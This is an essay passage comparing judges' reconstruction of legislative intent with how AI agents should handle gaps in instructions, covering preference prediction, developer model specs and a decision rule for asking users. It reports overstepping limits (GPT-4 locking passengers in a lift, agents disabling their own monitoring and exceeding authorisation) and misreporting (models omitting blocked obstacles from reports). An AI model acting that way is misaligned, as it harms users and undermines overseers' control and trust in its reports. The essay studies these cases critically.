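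A model can have a low average error by predicting that everyone is fairly typical, but its predictions will be poor for unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested personality predictions for this problem and found that many models' predictions stayed close to general expectations about how people score. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. Average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an AI system understands a particular user, especially one whose tastes differ from most people's.

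A model can sometimes predict a person's answers better when it is given less information about them. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method for learning which of a person's earlier answers matter for each new question. When a small model was given this selection instead of the complete record, the share of answers it predicted exactly rose from 57.3 to 62.3 per cent in one round of the survey and from 55.8 to 62.6 per cent in another. Posner's judge may face a similar problem, since much of the material he has to read will have no bearing on the unforeseen case.

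The Twin-2K-500 score came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so it does not show the limit of what current systems can do. But even a more capable model cannot infer a preference that leaves no trace in the person's record. In those cases it would help to identify which predictions are likely to be wrong. The system in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) answered survey questions for online workers only when the model's confidence exceeded 75 per cent, and passed the rest to the worker. It answered 51.1 per cent of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 on a seven-point scale. That might be acceptable in a survey about preferences, but an error of one point can turn a neutral answer into mild approval. Whether an agent should act on such a prediction depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

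### Predicting what a patient would choose

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a similar tool to help medical surrogates, the Patient Preference Predictor. It would use a survey of many people's characteristics and treatment preferences to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, their claim about its accuracy concerned an "average person". Two people with the same age, religion, education and other recorded characteristics would get the same prediction, even if one had always dreaded hospitals.

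Later researchers proposed a personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language model that would be trained on the patient's own digital records. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the idea, pointing out that surrogates are often inaccurate and find the task very stressful. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that doctors and relatives can look directly at any relevant evidence in the records, and that without such evidence the model may produce a plausible answer based at best on patterns in the general population.

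The second half of the dilemma is convincing, and it would apply equally if a judge asked a model what Congress would have wanted. If the legislative record contained no evidence on the point, the model would have to base its answer on general information about legislators. The first half is weaker, because useful evidence may be scattered across thousands of messages that mean little individually, and a family at the hospital has no time to read them. A model could find the relevant passages and show them to the family.

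*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that these predictors may be more reliable than relatives but acknowledges that research has yet to compare the two. It also says surrogates predict no better than chance, which fits the kappa scores in the stroke study better than the overall figure of 68 per cent. It cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect record of what someone once wanted could be misleading.

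### Typical legislators and unusual users

An average is more useful for predicting a legislature than for predicting a patient. A judge only has to predict which side would have had a majority, so mistakes about individual members may cancel out. But the medical rule worked because researchers had asked a large number of people about comas. No one surveyed the Congress of 1940 about laid-off veterans, and asking people today would reveal the values of a different period. Mistakes also do not cancel out when the judge makes the same one about every member, for instance by assuming they all shared the judge's own view of unions.

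A personal AI agent has to predict what one user wants, so a correct estimate of what most users want may be wrong for this one. The agent has some advantages over a judge, because it can keep a record of the user's choices and the user can correct it. That record will help most with familiar questions. After booking a hundred flights, the agent should know whether its user prefers an aisle seat, but it may still have very little evidence of whether she would want to cancel a trip because her sister has fallen ill.

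## When an AI agent should act on a reconstruction, ask or stop

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a file system, an email account or a web browser, and it carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Its instructions cover much less than a statute does, because people type them in a few seconds and leave out whatever seems obvious. When the instructions don't cover a situation, the agent can act on its best guess about what the user would have said, which is imaginative reconstruction on a small scale. It can also ask the user, or leave the matter alone. An agent that doesn't know whether its user would cancel a trip because of a sick sister can message her to ask, which Hand could not do with the Congress of 1940.

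### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The company advised its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI (2025) kept this advice in the October version. In an essay on its approach to the Spec, OpenAI also explained that it expects agents to fill in details on their own, provided they carefully control side effects.

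OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that the company made the change because models now take more consequential actions and so need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

The part of the new Model Spec closest to Hand and Posner concerns what OpenAI calls human intent, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length. OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". It also warns of the opposite mistake, where the model decides for itself what a person truly wants and so replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI therefore lets a model consider how the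 user might respond to new information or more time to think, so the model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But the model may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

Easterbrook made much the same complaint about judges who enforce a vote that Congress never took. OpenAI does not go as far as he did, because an agent that could never act on a prediction could not fill any gaps. According to Mowshowitz, under the new version models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and, if they can, cover every likely meaning of an ambiguous request. They should also check with users who might not stand by a request on reflection, or who might want to take up a new opportunity.

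Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes one of the new examples, in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. She has told it in another conversation that she is pregnant, and the model should not mention this. She never asked it to keep the pregnancy from her colleagues, but anyone can guess that she would want this. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because, as here, several reasons all support the same answer. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to Hand's surgeon. The case would be harder if she asked ChatGPT to explain to her colleagues why she cannot join them for a wine tasting. The true explanation is private, and the model cannot tell whether she is ready to share it, so it should ask her.

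Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies less on rules. In January 2026 it published a new "constitution" for Claude, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to exercise good judgment in novel situations, models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour. Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may well want several options, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new arguments. Where the constitution is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, judged by its wording, Anthropic's explanations and the company's broader intentions. This combines Posner's search for what the authors wanted with an approach closer to Dworkin's, in which the judge looks for the reading that best justifies the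 text.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models puts more weight on stopping. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported in September that the company intends to use the 37-page draft in developing its models from 2027. The draft is mainly meant to keep people in control. The magazine THE Journal reported that month that a model under the draft must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

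Microsoft's rule is a good one when an instruction or a safeguard forbids the only way to finish. Suppose an agent has to send a report by noon and the company's system blocks the attachment. The agent may be right that its user would rather send the report from a private account than miss the deadline, but the user may have no authority to waive the company's rule. Similarly, Anthropic would much rather Claude report that it cannot do a task than bypass a safeguard, and OpenAI's new Model Spec forbids a model to evade a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. Microsoft's rule gives less guidance when nobody has forbidden anything and the instructions just do not cover the case, and an agent that failed every task with such a gap would finish very few.

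These documents describe the companies' aims. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people now use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### How models read vague rules

Developers write such rules in ordinary language, so models have to interpret them, as judges interpret statutes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a reading can stray from what the rule's author expected. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The model learned from earlier passengers that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed not to know this got in and insisted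 on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe, then let them out some time later, reasoning that keeping them there had begun to do more harm than good.

Asimov's law contains words that support this, since the couple might have come to harm outside. But a building manager who had put the law into the lift's instructions would have been horrified, and the model needed only a little imaginative reconstruction to see that.

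He and colleagues focused mainly on Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In one stage, a model writes answers, criticises them using a randomly chosen principle and revises them. In another, a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and the developer uses those judgments as a training signal. If models disagree about what a principle requires, the trained model's behaviour will depend partly on which one judged the answers.

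To measure the disagreement, the researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules beginning "Your response must". They took 5,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection and asked five open models, versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, whether the answers complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two rules, one about equal treatment and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of them.

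The researchers also calculated the entropy of the verdicts, which measures how evenly the judges split. If a share *p* of the judges says an answer complies and the rest say it does not, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they divide equally. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

They then told the models how to interpret the rules. One instruction, "narrow", corresponded to textualism and another, "broad", to purposivism, and ten more came from the canons of construction. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when given no interpretive instruction. Without one, all five models leaned towards broad readings, though this varied by rule. The broad reading dominated completely for the rule on minimising existential risks to humanity,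 but most models read the rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly.

Limiting the permitted methods of interpretation can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that in principle it cannot, because it leaves fewer methods to choose from. If nine of twelve interpreters say yes and three say no, the entropy is 0.81. If a court then allows only six of the methods and these split three to three, the entropy rises to 1. The effect depends on which methods remain. The experiment is better evidence than the argument. In it, the limits reduced disagreement on average, though some instructions helped for one rule and not for another.

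The researchers also tried rewriting the rules. They asked a single model to apply each rule in twelve ways, picked out the conversations on which the twelve verdicts were most divided, and had a smaller model revise the wording until the verdicts were less divided. In one rule, an answer "must discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty became an answer "must not promote or condone" them, and average entropy on the 5,000 test conversations fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Replacing "must minimize overall threats to humanity" with wording about prioritising actions that reduce global risks lowered average entropy from 0.413 to 0.033.

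The torture example suggests where some of the agreement came from. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture. Under the old wording, a literal reader may say that a pancake recipe breaks the rule because it fails to oppose torture, while a sensible reader says that the rule doesn't apply. Under the new wording, both will say that the recipe complies. But the new rule also requires less. A model that calmly lists the supposed advantages of slavery for a school essay, without recommending it, might satisfy the new rule and break the old one. Most of the seven human reviewers found no substantial change of meaning in the revisions the researchers selected. Still, judges can all misread a statute in the same way, and the researchers accept that more consistent verdicts need not match what the author of a rule wanted.

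Imaginative reconstruction can draw on the debates and committee reports that legislatures leave behind, but He and colleagues point out that the rules used in Constitutional AI had no comparable record. A model asked to apply "choose the response that is most acceptable" could not look up what the people who wrote that rule were worried about. Developers have since supplied some of this information. Anthropic's 2026 constitution explains the reasons for its guidance, and OpenAI has put the source text of the Model Spec in a public repository, where it intends to keep publishing new versions. An interpreter can therefore see what OpenAI removed and added, as Burton could when he traced the Trading with the Enemy Act through nine amendments. These documents have the weakness that Gluck and Bressman found in committee reports, since companies also write them for the public, customers and regulators.

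### The case for treating models as judges

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human wishes and values. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, thinks it has the same structure as jurisprudence, the theory of how judges should decide cases. A judge extends patterns from earlier cases to a new one, much as a language model extends patterns from its training data to a new prompt. When the patterns support several answers, both need something else, such as principles, to choose between them. Both also have to act consistently with a lawmaker's wishes in situations the lawmaker did not predict.

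Caputo objects to treating AI only as a tool for judges, because models already interpret language and decide between courses of action, as judges do. Constitutional AI resembles Dworkin's theory, in which principles guide the reading of rules. Case-based methods, in which developers collect examples of right answers and a model reasons from the nearest one, resemble Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy. An agent that cannot find an answer in its instructions might do better with twenty decided examples than with another paragraph of principles, much as a lower court finds *Cabell* more useful than a general instruction to respect purpose.

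The comparison explains why developers keep running into the disputes of textualists and purposivists. But it does not establish that an agent should do what a good judge does, because the two work under different conditions. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on why it is hard to make rules for the future: lawmakers suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". They do not know what will happen, and they have not yet decided what they would want if it did. A judge can do nothing about either problem when the legislature that passed the law is gone. An agent can often deal with both by describing the new situation to its user and waiting for a reply.

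### What an agent can ask, and whom

When a user answers a question, the agent learns more than a judge could learn from a perfect reconstruction. Suppose the agent asks whether to cancel the trip, and the user, who had not thought about it, decides to fly out and come home two days early. No record of her earlier choices contained that answer, because she made the decision only when the agent asked. The agent is then carrying out a decision she made, so Easterbrook's objection no longer applies.

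An agent with one user also avoids most of the trouble over collective intent. It does not have to combine nine councillors' views of scooters or work out who would have set the agenda. But agents often have more than one principal. Under what OpenAI calls the chain of command, instructions may come from OpenAI, from the developer who built a product on its model, and from the user, and when they conflict, the higher source ordinarily prevails. This ranking resolves conflicts between clear instructions, but it doesn't help the agent work out what a higher source would have wanted in a case that source never considered.

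Suppose an airline builds a booking assistant and instructs it to offer only the airline's own flights. A storm grounds the whole fleet, and a customer asks how to get home for a funeral. The assistant can ask the customer questions, but her answers are no evidence of what the airline wants, and the airline's developer is not in the conversation. The assistant is in the position of a judge who cannot ask the legislature what it meant. It may reason that the airline would allow an exception, because the rule protects sales, there are no sales to protect today, and stranded customers will remember who helped them. Or it may reason that the airline would refuse, because it has its own arrangements with particular partners and would not want an assistant choosing among its rivals. A good course would be to tell the customer that the assistant can book only this airline's flights, so that she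 knows to look elsewhere at once. The assistant can do this without deciding what the airline would have said about its rivals.

OpenAI evidently recognises the problem, since it asks models to approach instructions from developers and from OpenAI, including the Model Spec itself, the same way they approach a user's. A running agent usually can't ask OpenAI what it meant by a passage in the Spec, just as Posner couldn't ask the Congress of 1976 what it meant. Imaginative reconstruction is therefore most necessary for the instructions with the most authority, which also affect the most people.

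An agent also lacks the safeguards that apply to a judge's decisions. In *Friedrich*, Chicago's lawyers could argue against the award, Posner had to answer them in writing, and the Supreme Court could decide the same question the other way two years later. An agent that deletes a shared folder has heard only from the person who gave the order. A colleague whose photographs were in the folder had no chance to object and may not find out for weeks. Judges also rule on events that have already happened, and the loser can often delay payment during an appeal, but an agent's actions take effect as it works. Many copies of the same model also run at once, so they may all make the same wrong guess at about the same time.

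These differences are reasons for an agent to ask more often than a judge could, and to act on a guess less readily. They don't justify asking about everything, since a user who has to approve every file name gains little by delegating the work.

### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a rule for this. Let *U* be how good an outcome is for the user, which depends on what the agent does and on what she really wants. The agent should ask when

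E[max *U*] − max E[*U*] > cost of asking.

E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The first term is the value of learning what she wants and then choosing the best action for it. The second is the value of the best action the agent can choose without knowing. The difference is the value of a reliable answer.

Suppose a user tells an agent to clear old files. The agent finds a folder that nobody has opened for six years and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants it gone. Deleting it is worth 10 if she does, and -500 if she wants to keep it, perhaps because it holds the only copy of her tax records. Leaving it alone is worth 0 either way, and interrupting her to ask subtracts 1.

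Deleting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500, which is −41. Leaving the folder is worth 0, so it is the agent's best choice without asking. If the agent asks, nine times in ten it will learn that deletion is right and gain 10, and otherwise it will leave the folder and lose nothing, for an average of 9. The answer is therefore worth 9 − 0 = 9, and after subtracting 1 for asking, the net gain is 8.

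Being right nine times out of ten is thus not nearly good enough here. The result changes with the agent's confidence:

| Chance that the user wants the folder deleted | Delete now | Ask first | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −474.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −245 | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | −41 | 8 | 0 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 9.49 | 8.99 | 0 |

The agent should leave the folder alone without asking if the chance that deletion is wanted is below 10 per cent, ask if it is between 10 and 99.8 per cent, and delete the folder if it is above 99.8 per cent. None of the methods described earlier for predicting a particular person's wishes is reliably that accurate.

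The agent can often avoid having to ask by choosing an action that is easier to undo. Suppose it moves the folder to a place from which the user can restore it. This clears her desktop just as well, and the loss from a mistake is only 5, for her annoyance. Moving the folder is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5, which is better than the 8 from asking. By the formula, an answer is now worth only 9 − 8.5 = 0.5, less than the loss from interrupting her. The agent should move the folder and tell her where it is. Judges seldom have this choice, since a court cannot convict the surgeon provisionally while the legislature decides whether it meant the law to cover him.

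The formula holds only if the user reads the question and answers it correctly. People who receive many requests for approval start to approve them without looking. If the user would approve a mistaken deletion with probability *q*, asking is worth 8 − 50*q*, because one time in ten the folder is precious and approving its deletion loses 500. Once she approves more than 16 per cent of mistaken deletions, asking is worse than leaving the folder alone. The wording of the question therefore matters as much as the decision to ask it. She can easily approve "Delete 214 old files?" without looking, whereas "This folder contains tax returns from 2015 to 2020, and I can find no other copy. Delete it?" gives her a reason to stop.

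The 90 per cent is the least reliable number in the calculation, because the agent estimates how likely its reconstruction is to be right using the same judgment that produced it. Hand's rule that a judge must be sure has the same flaw. An agent that wrongly puts its certainty at 99.9 per cent will act without asking when it needed to ask. When a mistake would be very serious and asking takes little time, a developer may do better to require the agent to ask whatever its estimate, just as banks require customers to confirm large transfers.

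The formula also ignores authority. An agent may be almost certain that its user would approve of it reading a colleague's messages to find a missing invoice, and the expected benefit may be large, but the user has no right to give that permission. In October 2026 ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that some of the company's agents had taken routine instructions as permission for much more than anyone had authorised. An agent should apply the formula only to choices that its principals were entitled to leave to it. If a rule forbids the action, the rule still applies however likely it is that somebody would have approved, and Microsoft is right to prefer a failed task.

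OpenAI has added a related safeguard: agents must treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise. Without this rule, an agent might treat losing the tax records as harmless because the folder looks like something a researcher made up. Mowshowitz reasonably asks why OpenAI limited the rule to side effects, since the intended effects of an action may be equally real.

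### When nobody answers

Suppose the agent finds the same folder while its user is on a long flight with no connection. The agent can't ask, so it has to choose between deleting the folder, worth −41, and leaving it, worth 0. It should leave the folder, carry on with the rest of the work and put the question at the top of its report. Unlike Posner's platoon commander, whose attack fails if he waits, the agent loses little by waiting, because the folder can stay where it is for another week.

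Suppose the folder is on a shop's server, which will run out of space during the night and stop taking orders. The agent is then in the officer's position. Leaving everything alone has a value of −100, while deleting the folder still has an expected value of −41, so an agent with only these two choices should delete it. With the other numbers unchanged, acting on the guess is better whenever the value of doing nothing is below −41. A fixed instruction to stop whenever the user is out of reach would be a mistake here, as stopping in front of the pillbox would be for the officer.

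In practice, though, agents usually have more than two choices. This one might compress the folder, delete temporary files that a program can recreate, or clear just enough space to last until morning. An agent that believes it faces an emergency should first look for an action that keeps the user's options open, partly because urgency is an easy excuse for not asking.

The harm from waiting also depends on how long the agent must wait for an answer. If the user lands in three hours and the disk won't fill up for ten, the agent can wait for her. Congress can answer a court too, but it took eight months to respond on experts' fees and has never responded on the miners' deadline. An agent should therefore be slower than a judge to conclude that it must decide without an answer.

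### Whether agents notice that they should ask

An agent must notice that information is missing before it can decide whether to ask for it. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025). They replaced detailed bug reports with vaguer summaries and let coding agents question a simulated user who had the full report. Agents that asked questions obtained important details and fixed considerably more bugs than agents working from the summary alone. But the models had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones, and they tended to start work without asking unless explicitly encouraged to ask.

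The models in that experiment are now old, and current ones are far better at programming. The experiment also overstates the value of asking questions, because the simulated user always had the answer and never tired of giving it. A real user may not know the answer and may be hoping that the agent does. Still, better programming skills don't necessarily remove the difficulty that the researchers found. A more capable agent can produce a complete and plausible result from a vaguer request, and the more plausible the result, the harder it is for either the agent or the user to notice that it rests on a guess.

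Two of the five rules on which He and colleagues' models disagreed most are directly relevant here. One told a model to minimise assumptions about the user that the conversation did not support, and the other told it to show a clear preference for human control. Developers can easily write such rules, but models may read them very differently when deciding whether a particular assumption goes too far.

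The legal cases suggest some warning signs for an agent. In *Locke*, the misprint near the filing deadline was a reason to think that the drafters had been careless about the date as well. An instruction that refers to a file that does not exist, or to "the usual format" when there are two, suggests that its author had a different situation in mind. An agent should also be suspicious if an instruction turns out to have much larger effects than its author probably expected, such as when "clear old files" would delete a third of the disk.

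### Disclosing a guess

Posner told judges who had run out of evidence to admit that they were making law. An agent that fills a gap should admit it too, for the more practical reason that its user is available to correct the guess if she hears about it in time.

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise twelve monthly sales reports, and the March file is missing. The agent can stop and ask, estimate March's figures from February and April, or summarise the other eleven reports. Any of these might be acceptable, but a summary of "the year" that does not mention the missing month is misleading even if every figure in it is correct, and the user may repeat it to people who never saw the files.

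OpenAI found omissions of this kind in its own tests. In November 2026, it reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the model before them. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An agent's conduct can therefore improve while its reporting gets worse. OpenAI also found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models could report the obstacles but needed prompting to do so. People who use the models without those instructions may hear less about what went wrong.

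Disclosure is much less of a burden than asking, since the user can read a note when it suits her and the agent does not have to wait. For a reversible action, it is often nearly as good as a question. In the folder example, the agent could move the files without asking because the loss from a mistake would be only 5, but that figure is right only if she knows where they went. If the agent says nothing, she may find in April that her tax records are missing, and the loss could be much closer to 500. A note after an irreversible deletion helps her much less, although it may stop the agent from doing the same thing again.

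A useful note separates what the user said from what the agent supplied. "You asked me to clear old files. I took that to mean files unopened for five years, and moved 214 of them to a folder called Archive" gives the user the instruction, the guess and a way to undo it. "I cleaned up your files as requested" presents the guess as the user's own decision. Agents also need to choose what to mention, because users won't read a report that lists every small assumption. By the same formula, an assumption belongs at the top if it could well be wrong and the user would mind if it were.

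In the new Model Spec, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he notes that the answer he got from Anthropic's Claude Opus was that it made no practical difference. There are good reasons to let a user reduce reports about her own files, but fewer to let her switch off reports about effects on other people, who did not give the agent its instructions and have no other way to learn how it interpreted them.
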